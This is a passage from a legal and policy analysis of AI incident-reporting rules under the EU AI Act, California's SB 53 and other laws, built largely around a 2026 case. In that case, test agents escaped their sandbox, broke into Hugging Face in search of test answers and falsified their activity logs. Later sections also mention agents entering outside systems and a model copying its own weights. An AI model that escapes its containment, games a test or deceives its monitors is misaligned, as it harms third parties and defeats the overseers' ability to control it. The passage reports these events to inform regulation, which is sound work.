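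Many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry. The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued in September 2025. Comments closed on 7 November, according to the Commission's web page *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In late May 2026 that page still had only drafts, and no final version seems to have been published, so the details below could change.

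The Act does not define "incident". The draft defines it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a function that does not work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in the technical documentation. It does not strictly separate the two. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any fault would qualify, including a stray copy of a file, so whether an incident is reportable depends mainly on the harm.

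The Commission's draft treats a fault as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count, as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment after relying on a system that misread a scan. However, the draft excludes incidents caused by users' wrong and unexpected use of the system. A provider could use that exclusion to argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake, and the authorities would not hear the argument unless somebody else reported the case.

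The draft defines the fundamental-rights outcome more narrowly than the Act does. Article 3(49) attaches the word "serious" to the other three outcomes but not to this one, yet the Commission considers an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission wants to avoid reports that need no action from the authorities, much as the Supreme Court worried about an avalanche of trivial information. On this reading, bonus software that underpaid one woman because of her sex would break equality law but not be reportable, while software that underpaid women throughout a large firm would be reportable. A court could reject the limit because the Act does not mention scale.

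The Commission considers damage to property serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Damage of €9,000 to a machine that cost €200,000 would not meet this threshold. The 5% is only a minimum, since the Commission also looks at the effect on people's livelihoods and whether the owner can repair the damage. The threshold suits machines better than stolen money, which has no purchase price, and the draft leaves unclear how to classify a large theft by an AI agent.

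### The clock under Article 73

The deadline for a report depends on the type of harm. The deadlines for general-purpose models, in the right-hand column, come from a voluntary code of practice.

| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
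| Widespread infringement (a serious incident that also harms collective interests across several member states) | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73(2), the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the deadlines as starting only when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found at least a likely link, whereas the European Commission counts the 15 days from awareness.

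An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that has not yet accepted the link can say that it is not yet aware of a serious incident. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a vendor of bonus software receives a complaint that women are getting lower bonuses, and on 22 March its reviewers conclude that the software is the likely cause. The report is due on 16 March if the vendor became aware when it received the complaint, and on 6 April if it became aware only when its reviewers reached their conclusion. The "reasonable likelihood" standard should prevent the vendor from waiting for proof, but the vendor is the first to judge what is likely.

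The European Commission's proposed reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), would make such a delay visible because it has separate fields for the date the provider detected the incident and the date it became aware that the incident was reportable. In the example, the vendor would have to enter two dates three weeks apart, and an authority could ask what happened in between. But a provider that decides an event is not reportable would not fill in the form.

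Two other rules limit the provider's discretion. If it is not yet clear whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, the provider should still send an incomplete report within the two-day deadline, according to the draft guidance. The provider must also inform the authorities before making a change to the system that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A routine update that overwrote the log files would count as such a change.

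On the Commission's reading, the two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruptions will rarely matter for high-risk systems, because operators of electricity, water and similar services already report disruptions under other EU laws. Where those laws impose equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products. The summary does not single out Article 73, but a duty that applies to high-risk systems can hardly take effect before the rules that define those systems.

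Systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could buy bonus software in 2026 and still be using it in 2031 with the same design, and the vendor would have no duty to report incidents. A deployer that wants notice of incidents in an older system would therefore need a contract that requires it.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

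The duty on the most capable models has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these rules, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold within a few years.

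Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days. It also relies on the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which was written for AI systems, the finished products, and not for the models inside them.

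The European Commission (2025) filled that gap in its guidelines for model providers. The guidelines apply the same four outcomes to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters by an outsider or by the model itself. These breaches need not injure anyone, so a provider would have to tell the AI Office about a theft of weights that California's provision on weights does not cover.

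This addition is open to challenge. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* acknowledges that it is not legally binding, and a provider could object that none of the four outcomes listed in Article 3(49) is a breach of security. The Commission included such breaches because they bear on Article 55's other duties, to reduce systemic risks and to protect the model against attack. It would be odd to require a provider to protect the weights but not to report their theft. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point.

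### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, according to TechInformed, and the first signatories included no company based in China.

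A company that signs the code signals its intention to follow it. The Commission then focuses on checking whether the company does so, and may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. A company that does not sign still has the duty in Article 55 and must show by other means how it complies. Meta did not sign, so it has no agreed number of days to report an incident and must do so "without undue delay", though the AI Office would probably judge its reports against the code's deadlines.

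Under the code, the reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and the duty covers harm that the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood. If a security team learns on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied a model's weights, the first report is due by 6 March, with updates at least every four weeks. If the company finishes its corrective measures on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a form for these reports that the Commission issued in November 2025. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

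A company has less room under the code than under New York law to delay a report by not investigating. Signatories must search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and must tell users and downstream companies how to report one. They must keep the records for at least five years. According to the code's preamble, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices the incident, so tracking has to begin before one occurs.

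The provider still makes several judgements of degree. The code does not define a "serious" cybersecurity breach. If a model under test copied its own weights from secure storage to another company server, that would fit the code's definition of self-exfiltration, but the company could argue that the breach was not serious because the copy stayed internal and was deleted within the hour. If a safeguard had blocked the copy, the incident would be only a near miss. Signatories have to include data on near misses only when they can reasonably connect them with a serious incident that occurred.

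Another commitment in the code affects who inside the company makes these judgements. Signatories must allocate responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, and must describe the allocation in the safety framework they notify to the AI Office. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study the European Commission published on 28 October 2026, treats this allocation as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification. A company could use it to prevent the team that wants to ship the product from deciding whether an incident is serious.

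### What providers and deployers must tell each other

Under the high-risk rules, Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

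If the bureau discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028 that its bonus software has been marking down employees with foreign names, it must tell the vendor by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the vendor has not replied a day after receiving the message, the bureau must make the full report itself. This gives the authorities a second source, so a vendor cannot keep the incident from them by deciding that it was minor. But it works only if the deployer can see the harm, and the bureau would notice a pattern in bonuses more easily than a file in the wrong folder.

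A deployer must also tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred.

Article 20 places the corresponding duty on the provider. If a provider has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also tell the authorities. These duties apply even if no harm has occurred, so Article 20 can cover a test finding that Article 73 would not. The threshold is a breach of the Act's requirements, not importance to the deployer, so engineers who see a fault as ordinary room for improvement and fix it in the next release may conclude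 that they have nothing to disclose.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the bonus software runs on another company's language model, the software's vendor can use this article to ask for a clause on safety findings. But the article does not list safety findings among the agreement's required contents, and it protects the vendor, not the bureau.

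Model providers must also keep documentation up to date for companies that integrate the model into their own AI systems. Newly discovered limitations may belong in this documentation, but a file that customers have to consult protects them less than a same-day notice. The code's preamble acknowledges that cooperation with downstream companies "may involve entering into agreements to share information", which leaves the matter to contracts.

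None of these provisions requires a provider to tell a deployer about a finding just because the deployer would consider it important. In the original payroll case, the bureau's use of the model is probably not high-risk, in which case Articles 20, 25(4) and 26(5) do not apply. The test finding has caused none of the outcomes in Article 3(49), so Article 55 does not require the provider to report it to the AI Office. If a stray copy later exposed the bank details of 40,000 people, the leak could well be a large-scale infringement of data-protection law and therefore reportable. But the report would go to the AI Office, which keeps such information confidential, so the bureau would have to rely on data-protection rules or its contract to find out about the leak.

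### The Commission's powers over model providers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check a model provider's judgement. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, test a model itself under Article 92, and under Article 93 require a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses these powers if the discussions fail.

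The Commission first used its power to demand information within a month of gaining it. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 AI companies had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market, but dates the requests to 29 August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents. The Commission already knew about those incidents. Such requests are less useful against a provider that has wrongly classified an event as minor and told nobody, because the Commission would not know what to ask about.

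Regulators can learn of unreported incidents from other sources, though the routes are narrow. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as its engineers and contractors. A company that builds its own AI system on a model can formally complain about the model's provider. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, so a company that only uses a model, such as a payroll bureau, cannot formally complain that the provider failed to report.

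A model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, including by giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An honest misjudgement can therefore be punished if it was careless. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $980 million, or 11 days of revenue, compared with 16 minutes of revenue for California's maximum fine. The limit would be lower for a company growing that fast, because the law uses the previous year's turnover. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt a business more.

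## The Hugging Face breach under each rule, and the thresholds proposed since

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally stop them turned off. The agents in the test, AI systems that pursue a task without step-by-step supervision, left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they had reasoned Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The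 research nonprofit METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the breach injured nobody and did not affect the other models and datasets that customers keep on Hugging Face. A company lost control of its models in an alarming way, but the measurable harm was small. Rules based on the amount of harm classify such an event very differently from rules based on what the model did.

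### California's four limbs

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local does not give his reasoning on each of the threshold's four parts. The statute's wording supports him on three of them.

| Limb | The facts in July | Result |
|---|---|---|
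| Weights: unauthorized access, alteration or theft that results in death or injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights, and no injury | Not met |
| Mass harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An attack without human oversight, but no injuries and no sign of a loss near $1 billion | Not met on the natural reading |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody | Not met |
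| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified their activity logs during a test of hacking skill | Arguable |

If the legislature had ended the loss-of-control limb after the words "loss of control of a frontier model", OpenAI would have had to report the breach. The 15-day reporting period would have ended on 5 August, counting from 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

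The deception limb requires an attempt to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Falsified logs seem to fit, because a developer's staff rely on logs to see what agents have done. OpenAI could reply that the agents' goal was to get the test answers and that they misled its staff only incidentally. The act does not explain how to establish a model's purpose.

The limb's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably does not help OpenAI, because it designed this test to measure hacking. The company's lawyers could answer that hiding one's tracks is part of hacking, so any realistic hacking test invites it.

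The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act does not specify the baseline for the increase. The risk was no higher than on the day before the breach, since the agents had the same abilities on both days. But it was much higher than OpenAI had believed, since the company had relied on its test environment to contain them. The word "demonstrates" fits the second comparison better, because a demonstration can reveal a risk that already existed. Even on that reading, somebody has to connect a search for test answers with a disaster on the scale the act describes, and OpenAI could argue that the chance of such a disaster was still tiny.

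Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR published its findings about the logs in late August. His conclusion may have been right on the facts then public, but the most important evidence on the one arguable limb came later, from outside investigators whom OpenAI had allowed in. In September a spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That fairly describes the law when a thief breaks into an AI company and steals its staff's emails, but it does not address a breach like July's, in which the AI company's own models were the intruders.

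### The claim that California exempts evaluations

KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local similarly described the reporting duty as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. Both overstate the exception for evaluations, which applies only to the deception limb.

If the agents had looked for their answers on a hospital's network and caused its monitors to fail, and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control that caused a death, even though the episode began in a test. A compliance team that relied on the press accounts would wrongly treat everything in its test environments as exempt.

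Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A state that has received no reports cannot easily tell whether companies are hiding incidents or have had none that qualify. Since July, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents entered other organizations' systems, and Reuters has linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those either.

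Governor Gavin Newsom's office told critics that the state had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's yearly review does not cover the four limbs, so changing them would need a new bill. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach. His case does not have to depend on the reporting duty, since the act's rules on safety frameworks and false statements also bind OpenAI.

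### New York, Illinois and the securities rule

If New York's and Illinois's acts had been in force in July, OpenAI would have had to apply the same four limbs, and the event would have failed three of them for the same reasons, but the reporting deadline would have been different. If OpenAI had had the falsified logs on 21 July, and they had been enough for a reasonable belief that the event met the deception limb, its report would have been due 72 hours later, on 24 July.

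The period could have started much earlier. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, considers it an open question what the company knew and when. The answer might not matter legally in California if "discovering" an incident means concluding that it qualifies. Under the reasonable-belief test, a court would have to settle the question. The May activity may well have been too minor to suggest any catastrophic risk, but OpenAI would have had to show that from its own records instead of pointing to the date of a committee meeting.

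New York's act also requires a link between the model and the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have one because it had been released, unlike the other model. If the agents that falsified the logs ran only on the unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that the act did not apply to them.

The federal rule on cybersecurity incidents, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, did not apply to OpenAI because its shares are not publicly traded. If they had been, the agents' effect on OpenAI's own network would have mattered more than the break-in at Hugging Face. KQED reports that the agents moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network before they reached the internet, which could count as an incident on the company's own systems. Managers would then have had to decide whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. On 21 July, without the hindsight that a state investigation and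 an inquiry in Brussels now provide, they would have had to estimate the likelihood and cost of such consequences, as the Supreme Court's approach in *Basic* requires.

If a payroll bureau was running GPT-5.6 Sol unattended on bank details, none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the bureau that the same model had helped drive the attack.

### Whether OpenAI had to report in the European Union

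OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required the report, and warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that there was a duty. The disagreement is about the type of harm and the breach's origin in a test.

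The breach does not fit the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49) well. Nobody died or fell ill, and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Hugging Face's property still served its purpose, so the property probably did not suffer serious harm on the Commission's reading. The breach might have infringed data-protection law if the agents copied personal data, but KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data.

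The better ground for a duty to report is the "serious cybersecurity breach" category, which the Commission added in its guidelines for model providers. OpenAI's models defeated OpenAI's own security and then attacked another company, which is hard to describe as anything else. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 21 July, the Code of Practice's five-day limit made the report due on 26 July. The guidelines are not binding, though, so OpenAI could have disputed the category.

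The dispute about testing is more fundamental. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx explains. Several lawyers therefore think the Act did not apply in July. A Commission official disagreed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

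The official's reading has some support. One of the two models was apparently already on the market, so an exemption for unreleased models would not obviously protect it. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* also points out that Article 55 obliges providers to assess and reduce risks from the *development* of their models. That duty would mean little if the Act ignored everything before launch. But the Act does not state the test the official described. And if an exempt experiment becomes regulated the moment it goes wrong, a developer has no firm basis for planning its controls beforehand.

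Even the Commission official's broad reading would leave many events out. If OpenAI's agents had tried to leave the test environment and a safeguard had stopped them, the rules would not have applied. A developer's duty to report an escape would also depend partly on whom its agents attacked. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company with no European business, OpenAI could have said that the EU market was unaffected.

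In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat RubyGems differently from the Hugging Face breach, but it made that decision itself, and the AI Office can assess the decision only because it learned of RubyGems some other way.

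### The AI Office's inquiry

In mid-October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), who relays the Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* without having verified it independently, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the office had judged the documents insufficient. Constantin also writes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to the leading developers had covered three topics, including whether they ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of.

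On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, which Virkkunen described to Portuguese journalists three days later. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them occurred in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She confirmed that the companies had been filing reports. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because it had learned of some cases from the press and partly because companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

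Her remarks separate two problems, only one of which a lower threshold would address. A provider would have to report a known incident that it had considered too minor, but a provider that never noticed its agents' conduct would have nothing to classify under any threshold.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would let it pursue the companies without deciding whether each breach was a reportable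 "serious incident".

The breach came before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did in July. The Commission could more easily pursue any failure that continued into August.

### Proposals since the breach

Arnold and Llerena concluded within weeks that the breach showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. The most developed set of proposals is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara that the research organisation GovAI published on 18 September. Kara observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents had breached and the AI firms themselves, although several jurisdictions already required reporting. He makes seven recommendations, which the right-hand column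 applies to the events of July.

| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect on the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | OpenAI would have had to report the escape even if the agents had then attacked nobody |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have relied on the fact that the agents were in a test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would not have needed OpenAI's permission, or had to accept its limits |
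| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were before 21 July |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could have compared the falsified logs with a protected copy |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI could have reported its first suspicions with less legal risk |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | Other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same weakness |

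Only the recommendations on near misses and on testing change the threshold, and a legislature would need to adopt both. If California dropped the injury requirement but exempted every evaluation, OpenAI could still have withheld an escape from a test. If it explicitly covered evaluations but kept the injury requirement, the loss-of-control limb would still not have covered the July breach.

The recommendation on investigations creates a new threshold, because someone has to decide which incidents are "sufficiently serious". That decision is easier to entrust to an agency than the decision to report, because the agency already has a report and can compare the event with other companies' incidents. A developer making the decision would have a reason to describe the event as mildly as possible.

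State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, the broader bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because it gave the state several ways to act. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener has an interest in that conclusion because he is running for Congress partly on AI safety. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

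The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers support, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) two months before the breach. The brief calls for timely notification of "actionable information to the right sets of actors". Whether information is actionable depends on who receives it. On 13 July an emergency agency in California could have done little with the news that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, while Hugging Face could have closed the affected accounts within minutes. None of the state reporting duties requires notice to the victim of an attack. A standard based on actionable information would therefore have to specify several recipients, each with its own threshold, and a developer might reasonably send a deployer a finding that no regulator needs.

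The AI item that Strauss and colleagues propose for Form 8-K would not have covered OpenAI, because it is a private company. If OpenAI had been listed, the July breach would probably have qualified because of its legal consequences. A federal statute on dangerous model behaviour could cover private companies too. But the three state acts would accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, so a federal law with a high threshold could reduce the incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois receive.

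### The case for a high threshold, and the replies

The most common objection to a lower threshold is that it would produce too many reports. Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how many there would be. After the Hugging Face breach, the company reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. If the law required a report whenever an agent entered someone else's system without permission, Anthropic would have had three incidents to report, and 15 providers with the same record would have had 45 in total. Any regulator could read that many reports, though the true number may be higher because a review can miss incidents.

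A trigger that covered every act outside an agent's authorised limits would produce far more reports. At the payroll model's rate of stray copies, 140,000 sessions would produce 210 reports about one small fault. A legislature could avoid this by asking for one report per fault, with a count of occurrences, or by limiting the trigger to agents that leave the developer's own network. The volume of reports is therefore a good reason to choose carefully which near misses to include, but not a reason to exclude them all.

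Regulators' capacity is a more serious limit. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report that developers send, and it also handles many other emergencies. It could miss an important report among a large number of technical ones. The AI Office has more specialised help, including a scientific panel, but it still lacked an overall picture after receiving the companies' reports. In November it asked mostly for basic information, such as the number of incidents, their location and the models involved. A short standard form would provide this with little work for either side, and the regulator could then ask for detail about the few cases that worried it.

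Reporting also costs the developer money, but writing a report costs much less than an independent investigation, the expensive item on GovAI's list. A law could require a brief notice for every listed near miss and an investigation for only a handful. A developer that objects to being second-guessed would still be dissatisfied, but cost alone does not justify leaving near misses unreported.

The argument for secrecy is stronger when other companies may be using software with the same flaw, as they might have been when OpenAI realised how its agents had escaped. But the state acts keep reports confidential, and a law can also let a developer report the event within days and give the technical details after the flaw is repaired.

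The prospect of liability may discourage early reports more than anything else. A developer that reports a suspicion creates a dated document that a prosecutor or a victim can later use against it. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but a court can still use the facts in the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, goes further and recommends safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting framework.

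It is difficult to decide how much a safe harbour should protect. Suppose OpenAI had reported at the first suspicious sign and Hugging Face had then sued for the cost of repairing its systems. A narrow safe harbour would stop Hugging Face from using the report as evidence but would let it prove its case from its own records, which allowed it to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions. A broad one would bar the claim and leave the victim to pay for the developer's mistake. But even under a narrow one, a victim without good records might lose a claim that it should win if the report is the only evidence of what went wrong. A legislature could let the victim obtain the underlying logs while protecting the report itself, so that reporting would leave the developer no worse off than staying silent.

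OpenAI's disclosure in July is weak evidence of how well companies behave without such protection, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI's link to it might have come out anyway. The incentive to stay silent is much stronger when only the developer knows, as with the payroll provider's three stray copies.

The 2024 proposal also suggests a financial incentive that resembles a bond. A developer would pay a sum before joining the framework and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. If the sum were $50 million and the developer recovered $10 million a year, concealing an incident in the first year could cost it all $50 million. By the fifth year only $10 million would be at risk, although the developer's models would probably be more capable by then and an incident more serious. The regulator could solve this by requiring a new payment for each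 generation of models, but it would still have to discover the concealment before it could keep the money.

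## How findings go unreported

When only the provider knows about a finding, nobody outside the company can object to its silence. Whether anyone else hears about the finding then depends largely on the provider's interests, which can differ sharply from the deployer's even when both would agree on the facts.

### What each side gains from notice

Suppose a provider finds a fault that might cause a loss at one deployer. Six quantities determine whether the provider and the deployer would each gain from a notice. The values below are illustrative.

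| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the fault leads to the loss | Varies |
| *L* | Size of the loss | $5 million |
| *r* | Fraction of the loss that a notice would prevent | 0.5 |
| *s* | Share of the loss that the provider bears | 0.1 |
| *R* | Provider's cost of disclosing, including lost sales and legal work | $200,000 |
| *c* | Deployer's cost of handling the notice | $2,000 |

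The provider gains from notifying only if *p·s·L·r* exceeds *R*. A notice would reduce the provider's share of the loss by 0.1 × $5 million × 0.5, or $250,000, so the provider gains only if *p* is above 80%. The deployer gains from a notice if *p·(1−s)·L·r* exceeds *c*. A notice would reduce the deployer's share by $2.25 million, so the deployer gains whenever *p* is above about 0.09%. The provider's threshold is 900 times as high as the deployer's.

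At a probability of 10%, the provider would spend $200,000 on a notice to save itself an expected $25,000, while staying silent would cost the deployer an expected $225,000. Above about 8%, a notice benefits the two companies combined, because the expected saving covers both their costs. Below that, the deployer still wants the notice, but only because the provider pays for it.

The provider's threshold depends heavily on *R*. A public statement might cost it $200,000, but a confidential message to one customer might cost $5,000, and the provider would then gain from notifying at any probability above 2%. A cap on liability reduces the incentive to notify. If the contract caps the provider's liability at $500,000, it pays that amount whether the deployer loses $5 million or $2.5 million, so notifying saves it nothing.

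The calculation leaves out penalties, reputation and the chance that somebody else discovers the fault. Suppose the provider would lose a further $1 million in fines and lost trust if its silence were discovered. At a 10% probability of loss, it would then gain from notifying if it thought the chance of discovery was above 17.5%. One disclosure can also protect many deployers. If ten deployers faced the same risk and *R* stayed the same, the provider's threshold would fall from 80% to 8%.

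The calculation also treats *p* as known, but the provider has to estimate it and may not know how the deployer uses the model. Nothing suggests that companies actually do this calculation, and many engineers would report a danger even if doing so hurt their employer. But the calculation does show that commercial pressure favors not reporting.

In most of the 2026 incidents, the victims had no contract with the developer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that companies are mostly not responsible for such break-ins, partly because the main US law against hacking requires proof of intentional access. If that is right, *s* is close to zero, and a developer has little financial reason to warn a victim beyond the fear of being found out.

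### Putting off the determination

When the deadline starts only once the provider determines that an incident is reportable, weeks can pass before a report without anyone deciding to hide anything. The root cause may be unclear, the team may be busy, and the meeting to classify the event may be postponed repeatedly.

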